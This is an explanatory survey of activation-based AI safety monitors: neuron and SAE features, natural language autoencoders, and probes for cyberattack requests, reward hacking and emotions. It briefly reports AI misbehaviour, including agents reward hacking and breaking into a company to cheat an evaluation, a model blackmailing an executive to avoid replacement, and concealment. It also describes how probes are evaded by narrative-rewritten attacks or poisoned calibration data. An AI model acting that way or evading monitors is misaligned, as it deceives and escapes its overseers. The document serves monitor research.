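Training a good SAE takes billions of tokens, and some researchers have asked whether the model's own neurons could work instead. Arora and colleagues had found neurons about as sparse as SAE features. Whether a neuron represents one concept depends partly on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text, without labels or training.

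Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatic description, and a readout of what the neuron adds to the model's output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *AXBENCH* found the same order for SAE features.

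Using more than the description is sensible. Shone and Dunlap note that the automatic description of when one neuron activates doesn't mention John, even though the neuron adds "John" to the model's output. Better descriptions may help. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions, and for some neurons a model could use these to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But the descriptions were most precise for strong activations, and a detector's mistakes are more likely to be on examples with weak activations.

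Neurons look more promising for auditing than for detection. When a company fine-tunes a model, each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one, so an auditor can compare them directly. SAEs trained separately on the two versions wouldn't line up like this. Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models with planted backdoors, to emergent misalignment, and to "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. In a separate study of models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Like features, neurons were most useful when the auditor didn't yet know what to look for.

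### A dictionary made from signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, go further and use the raw activation's own coordinates. They run each word in the model's vocabulary through the model by itself and record only whether each number in its activation is positive or negative. For a given concept, each coordinate gets the score

(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

where p⁺ is the share of the concept's words on which the coordinate is positive and p⁻ is the same share for all other words. If a coordinate is positive on 90% of animal words and 30% of the rest, it scores 0.8. The method keeps every coordinate that scores at least 0.75. To test a new word, it counts how many of those coordinates have the expected sign, so a word that matches on 34 of 40 scores 0.85.

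This version needs a list of words for each concept, and the researchers wrote 50-word lists by hand. Another version works without lists by starting from one word, finding the words with the most similar signs, and sorting them into groups. The neighbours of "France" split into one group with "Paris" and another with "Spain" and "Italy". Repeating this for every word produced catalogues of between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts, depending on the model and layer, with AUCs of 0.986 or higher.

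Those AUCs are less impressive than they look, because the method forms each group from words with similar signs, so the signs are bound to distinguish the group from random words. A fairer test used the hand-listed concepts on running text, where the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96 across models. When a word had two meanings, the signs gave the higher score in the right context 69–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

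Nalagatla and colleagues take their results as evidence that individual coordinates carry meaning, contrary to the usual view, but sign patterns preserve information along almost any set of axes. Two activations 30 degrees apart will differ in sign along about a sixth (30/180) of randomly chosen directions, and activations that are further apart will differ more often. Words with similar activations would therefore have similar signs even if no single coordinate carried meaning.

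The bigger limitation for a monitor is that these concepts are groups of words, such as "animals", so they don't include concepts like "wants help with something harmful". Nalagatla and colleagues propose to screen prompts by finding the words whose signs are closest to those of the prompt's last token. This relies on the model summarising the request at that token in terms that resemble single words.

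### Turning activations into text

All these methods choose from a fixed list of features, neurons or groups of words. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two language models, both copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, cut off at the layer the activation came from, produces an approximate copy of the activation from those paragraphs. Like an SAE, the pair is trained to reduce the squared error between the original and the reconstruction.

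The second model can learn from this error by ordinary gradient descent. Because the first model's output is sampled text, it has to learn by reinforcement instead: it writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raised this to 60–80%.

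The method helped when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. No one had labelled examples of this belief, and an SAE would be unlikely to have a feature for it.

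Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with an NLA found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents using other methods, and they could succeed without seeing the data that caused it.

The texts can be wrong, however. For example, an NLA's text might name a particular king when the passage mentions only the dynasty. Such errors are likely because training penalises a false detail only slightly if it leads the second model to nearly the right activation. The general theme is usually correct, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers rely on those.

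Some claims have no ground truth. For example, NLAs sometimes indicate that a model suspects it is being tested although it hasn't said so. They do this more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often when the researchers make a test more realistic, which we would expect if the readings were right. Editing the text provides another check. The researchers changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference, which worked about half the time.

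Using an NLA as a detector takes much more compute than using a linear probe. The probe needs one multiplication per number in the activation, while the NLA has to generate paragraphs of text with a full-sized model, and its output still has to be turned into a score. It makes more sense to use an NLA to find a problem and then train a probe to watch for it.

Anthropic has reasons to want more tools that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the company's interpretability team had moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so someone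 who reads only its written reasoning could miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. The team also investigates why models have behaved badly, for example by attacking real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An NLA suits such investigations because investigators don't have to guess the answer in advance.

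## When are raw activations enough, and what do they assume?

Raw activations are usually enough when the aim is to detect a concept rather than explain it, someone has already named the concept, the labelled examples cover the kinds of text the detector will be used on, and a linear or light attention probe can pick it out. Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Anthropic all published work on such detectors in 2026. None of these detectors uses SAE features, but they still depend on which examples, layer and tokens the researchers chose.

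### The four conditions

The concept needs a name because nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. The examples need to cover the expected variation because a probe learns whatever separates the classes in its training set. If every positive example is a short English request, training doesn't penalise a direction that fails on long or Korean requests.

If a simple probe on raw activations scores well on new kinds of text, the information it needs is already accessible. If it fails, the layer may not represent the concept, pooling may dilute the signal from the relevant tokens, or the boundary may be curved. In the last case, a small neural network on the same activations is worth trying.

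Finally, whether raw activations are enough depends on how the probe's score will be used. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a practitioner can learn from the score whether a model encodes a concept, but not how. That is enough for an alarm that sends a prompt to a more careful check, but an auditor who has to justify the alarm needs more than the score.

Under these conditions, the builder no longer has to assume that an SAE's dictionary contains the concept, that a few features represent it, that those features fire reliably, or that the reconstruction error contains little of it. The SAE's width, L0 and firing thresholds also no longer matter.

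### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use raw activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without an SAE. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

The researchers' selected probe first passes each token's activation x through a small neural network to get a new list of numbers, y. It then computes a weighted average of token scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest:

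score = max over windows of [Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ], with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

Here v scores a token and q determines its weight. (The probe has ten such pairs of v and q.)

Suppose one token in a prompt has a score of 5 and a weight of 9, and every other token has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. The weighted average is 45/18 = 2.5 over a window of ten tokens, but about 0.00005 over a prompt of 900,000. An ordinary attention probe, which averages over the whole prompt, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A probe that averaged within windows still worked on long prompts when it was trained only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

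The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, measured as a weighted average of false alarms and misses, compared with 6.18% for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 2.04% for prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting Flash. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the other 8% of prompts to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

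The results also show how much the training data's coverage matters. The training set had no jailbreaks and no attacks disguised as stories. The probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a narrative. Flash missed 21% of these, so they were hard for a full language model as well.

A plain linear probe was not enough for this job. But a better way to combine tokens, which doesn't need a dictionary, fixed most of the problem on long prompts.

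### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

An AI agent "reward-hacks" when it earns a good score without doing what the task intended, for example by finding the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks. Its examples range from copying a memorised solution to reasoning about hidden tests, so the figure covers much milder behaviour than a break-in.

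Goodfire, which chose SAE features for Rakuten's personal-data detector, used difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction for reward hacking. To check that the direction didn't just reflect a quirk of the code examples, the researchers looked for the web texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information it would need later.

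Those texts aren't code, so a coding quirk is an unlikely explanation. But they are only top examples, which can make a direction look cleaner than it is. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

An SAE dictionary could have been a poor choice for detecting cheating, since the SAE in Tiwari and colleagues' test left most of their probe's signal in the reconstruction error.

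### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token. The direction for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions.

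They then removed directions along which activations vary a lot in text without emotional content. If p₁, p₂ and so on are those directions, each with length 1, the cleaned vector is

v − Σ (v · pᵢ) pᵢ

For example, if v is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 4). Sofroniew and colleagues took the directions from neutral dialogues, using enough directions to cover half the variation. One team member explored dictionary features for emotions early in the project, but the vectors come from raw activations.

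One of their tests used two prompts with almost the same wording, in which a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose. A probe that only detected emotional words couldn't have distinguished the two prompts.

They also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%.

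Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts these results but explains them differently. The "desperate" vector may track a situation that people usually describe in emotional terms, such as an agent running out of options. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, adding the vector made the model cheat more on coding tasks without any visible desperation in its text. Peiris also notes that emotion probes can't detect anything perpendicular to all 171 directions. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives SAE results but no emotion-probe results for episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. Peiris proposes running both methods on those episodes.

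The disagreement matters little for detecting text about desperate situations, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to catch concealment with emotion probes, because nobody knows whether the 171 concepts include the right one for that purpose.

### Contrast data without shortcuts

A raw probe assumes that the concept is the only easily read difference between its positive and negative examples. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that two popular datasets violate this assumption. The harmful prompts in AdvBench all end in a full stop, while most of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca don't, so a classifier that looks only at the final punctuation has an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

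Emotion research had a similar problem. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objected that studies claiming to find emotion circuits had used texts containing explicit emotion words, so the circuits might only detect words such as "devastated". The stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used a month later avoid this objection because the instructions for writing them banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms.

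It is hard to remove every shortcut by inspection, but tests on new datasets can show whether a probe depends on its training sources. In Fomin's study of malicious-prompt classifiers, the fall in AUC on Llama also appeared on three other models:

| Model | AUC, same datasets | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
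| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results varied widely around the averages, across both datasets and models. On Llama, accuracy fell by 1 point on one dataset and by 25 on another. The probe detected 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents when applied to Llama's activations, but none of them when applied to the smallest Qwen model's.

Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could get the label right just by recognising the source. But the gap was still 12.5 points on datasets that mixed both classes. The best of seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, gained only 0.7 points.

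In this study, the result on Gemma-3-27B was the reverse of the one on Llama: a feature probe classified 76.2% of held-out prompts correctly and a raw probe 68.3%. Some of that difference could be due to a badly placed cut-off, since raw probes on Gemma ranked held-out prompts well, with an AUC of 0.920. The reversal is still a reason to test both kinds of probe on the model in question.

### The layer, the tokens and the pooling

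In April 2026, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions for harmful intent in two ways on the same layer of four small chat models. One method used the maximum of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the activation at the last token before the model's reply. The two directions were on average 73 degrees apart, so they had little in common.

Both were good detectors, each with an average AUC of about 0.99 on activations pooled its own way. When Llorente-Saguer tested each on activations pooled the other's way, the averages were still 0.98 and 0.94. If two directions are 73 degrees apart, projecting onto one captures about 29% of a difference that lies along the other (cos 73° ≈ 0.29). That can be enough for detection if the activations otherwise vary little along the direction they are projected onto.

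Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. The AUCs of the new last-token probes were 0.19 to 0.40 lower, but those of the new max-pooled probes changed by at most 0.02. So neither the last-token direction nor the max-pooled one should be called *the* model's harm direction. Like SAEs trained from different seeds, raw probes can find several different solutions that work about equally well.

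The angle may be unusually large here because taking the maximum combines values from different tokens, and the result may not match the activation at any of them. The models were also small, with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. But other work confirms that the choice of token matters. On Llama, Fomin's probe caught 65% of one set of harmful requests when it read the last token before the reply and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. On a set of attacks hidden in emails, it caught 29% from the last token before the reply and 71% from the last token of the user's message.

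A builder can also change what the model computes at the token the probe reads. Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes did this by asking a question about the concept. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message and tested the probes on held-out datasets. On Llama, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean didn't help. The instruction also helped probes that pool over many tokens. It takes little extra compute because the system adds it to a temporary copy of the model's stored computations, which also leaves the model's reply to the user unchanged.

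David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness, because meaningless labels worked almost as well. The instruction seems to make the classes easier to separate, whatever information the probe uses.

### A model that stays the same

A probe's weights and cut-off are fitted to one version of a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran them unchanged on updated versions of the models. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any case.

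If an update adds 0.2 to every score, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, so the AUC stays the same. But harmless prompts that were just below the cut-off are now above it. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the study's first phase and in two of nine in its second. In one other comparison it at least halved, which makes a monitor more likely to miss attacks.

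Shire and Kim restored the intended rate in all nine first-phase comparisons, without new labels, by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the cut-off. The stored prompts need protecting, because if an attacker replaces 1% of them with harmful prompts that score very highly, those prompts determine where the top 1% begins, and the new cut-off lets nearly every attack through.

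Feature probes don't avoid this problem, since an SAE trained on the old model's activations may fit the new model's activations worse.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can detect a concept in activations even if the model never uses it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both high only for harmful requests, but the model's later layers use only the first. A probe on the second number identifies harmful requests perfectly, yet changing that number doesn't affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

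Llorente-Saguer's study included altered versions of chat models from which other people had removed the direction that makes them refuse harmful requests. Probes detected harmful intent about equally well in the altered and original models, with AUCs within 0.003 of each other, so removing that direction had not removed the information about harmful intent.

Researchers use control tasks to test whether a probe is memorising. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a control task gives each word a random label, and a probe that learns these labels well can succeed by recognising words. A score of 95% on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the concept if the probe also scores 90% on the random ones, and much stronger evidence if it scores only 55% on them.

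Held-out datasets test whether a probe's success depends on its training source, which random splits of the same data can't show. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character didn't express it. On new dialogues of the same five kinds, the probe was right 39–83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion, and the researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the dialogues.

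Neither check shows whether the model uses the concept. For that, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activation and letting the model continue:

x′ = x − (w · x) w, where w has length 1

If removing w changes the model's answers much more than removing a random direction does, the model probably uses something along w. If the answers don't change, the model may not use w, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

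A probe's high accuracy is a poor guide to whether editing activations will have the intended effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of two models that handle both images and text, but editing activations along a single direction worked in one model and had no selective effect in the other. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B, where directions often identified a word's parent category reasonably well but gave only weak control over the model's predictions.

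Tiwari and colleagues found both kinds of information in one truth probe. They used an SAE to divide the features most aligned with the probe into those that also strongly affected the model's answer and those that didn't. Removing 54 features from the first group changed 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features from the second group and 1% for random features. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

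A monitor can work well on a concept the model doesn't use, as long as the monitor's reading stays correlated with the concept in new text. Interventions are necessary to steer the model with the direction or to claim that the direction explains the model's behaviour.

### A worked case: 500 labelled prompts

Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help writing phishing messages. It has 500 labelled prompts from five sources, with 50 positives and 50 negatives from each. The negatives should include questions about how to spot phishing, staff training notices and genuine emails from banks. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting only the topic.

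Before fitting a probe, the team should train a classifier on word counts, length and final punctuation. If its AUC is 0.98, the examples are too easy, and the team should add harmless prompts that use the same words before going further.

The first probe to fit is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the activations at the last token before the model's reply, with a difference of means for comparison. There are enough examples for both. Llorente-Saguer's difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, but a direction trained to rank the examples was still improving at 100. Three layers between the midpoint and two-thirds of the model's depth are enough to try at first.

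The team trains the probe on four sources and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested on every source. Each time, it chooses the layer and the penalty strength using only the four training sources, because choosing them on the fifth would make the result look too good. As a control task, it can also give each prompt template a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels.

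The 250 negatives are too few and too unusual to set a cut-off for a 1% false positive rate. The team could score 3,000 ordinary prompts and set the cut-off so that 30 score above it. Someone should read those 30, since a few may be real phishing requests. The team could then check the rate on a second sample of ordinary prompts.

Suppose the probe's recall at this cut-off is 88%, 86%, 84% and 80% on four of the held-out sources but 52% on the fifth. The average of 78% would hide the problem. What to do next depends on the missed prompts:

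| What the team finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| The missed requests are single sentences in long prompts | An attention probe, or the maximum over short windows |
| They are mostly in Spanish | More labelled examples in Spanish |
| They score just below the cut-off | A classification instruction, or a second check by a language model |
| They look like the ones the probe catches | An SAE, to list the features that differ between caught and missed prompts |

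Only the last finding calls for a dictionary, which the team would use to inspect the data. If the features reveal a shortcut, such as a greeting that appears only in the positive examples from some sources, the team can correct the examples and retrain the raw probe.

Replacing the raw probe with a feature probe needs stronger evidence. Both probes should use the same tokens and training sources, and each should have its own cut-off, set on the same ordinary prompts. They should then be compared on the positives that only one of them catches. Suppose the feature probe catches 26 that the raw probe misses, and the raw probe catches 8 that the feature probe misses. If the probes were equally good, each would catch about 17 of those 34, give or take 3, so 26 is unlikely to be luck. A split of 19 to 15 could easily be luck. The gain should also appear on several sources, because 50 positives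 from one source may all share the same quirk.

An SAE adds computation and maintenance even when it improves a probe. For each token, a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B needs 3,584 multiplications, while an SAE with 16,384 features needs about 59 million just to compute the pre-activations. The extra computation is small compared with running the model, but the SAE is also a second network to maintain and check after every update. A team that needs to show reviewers why a prompt was flagged might accept this extra work without any gain in recall, as long as people can understand the features that led to the flag.
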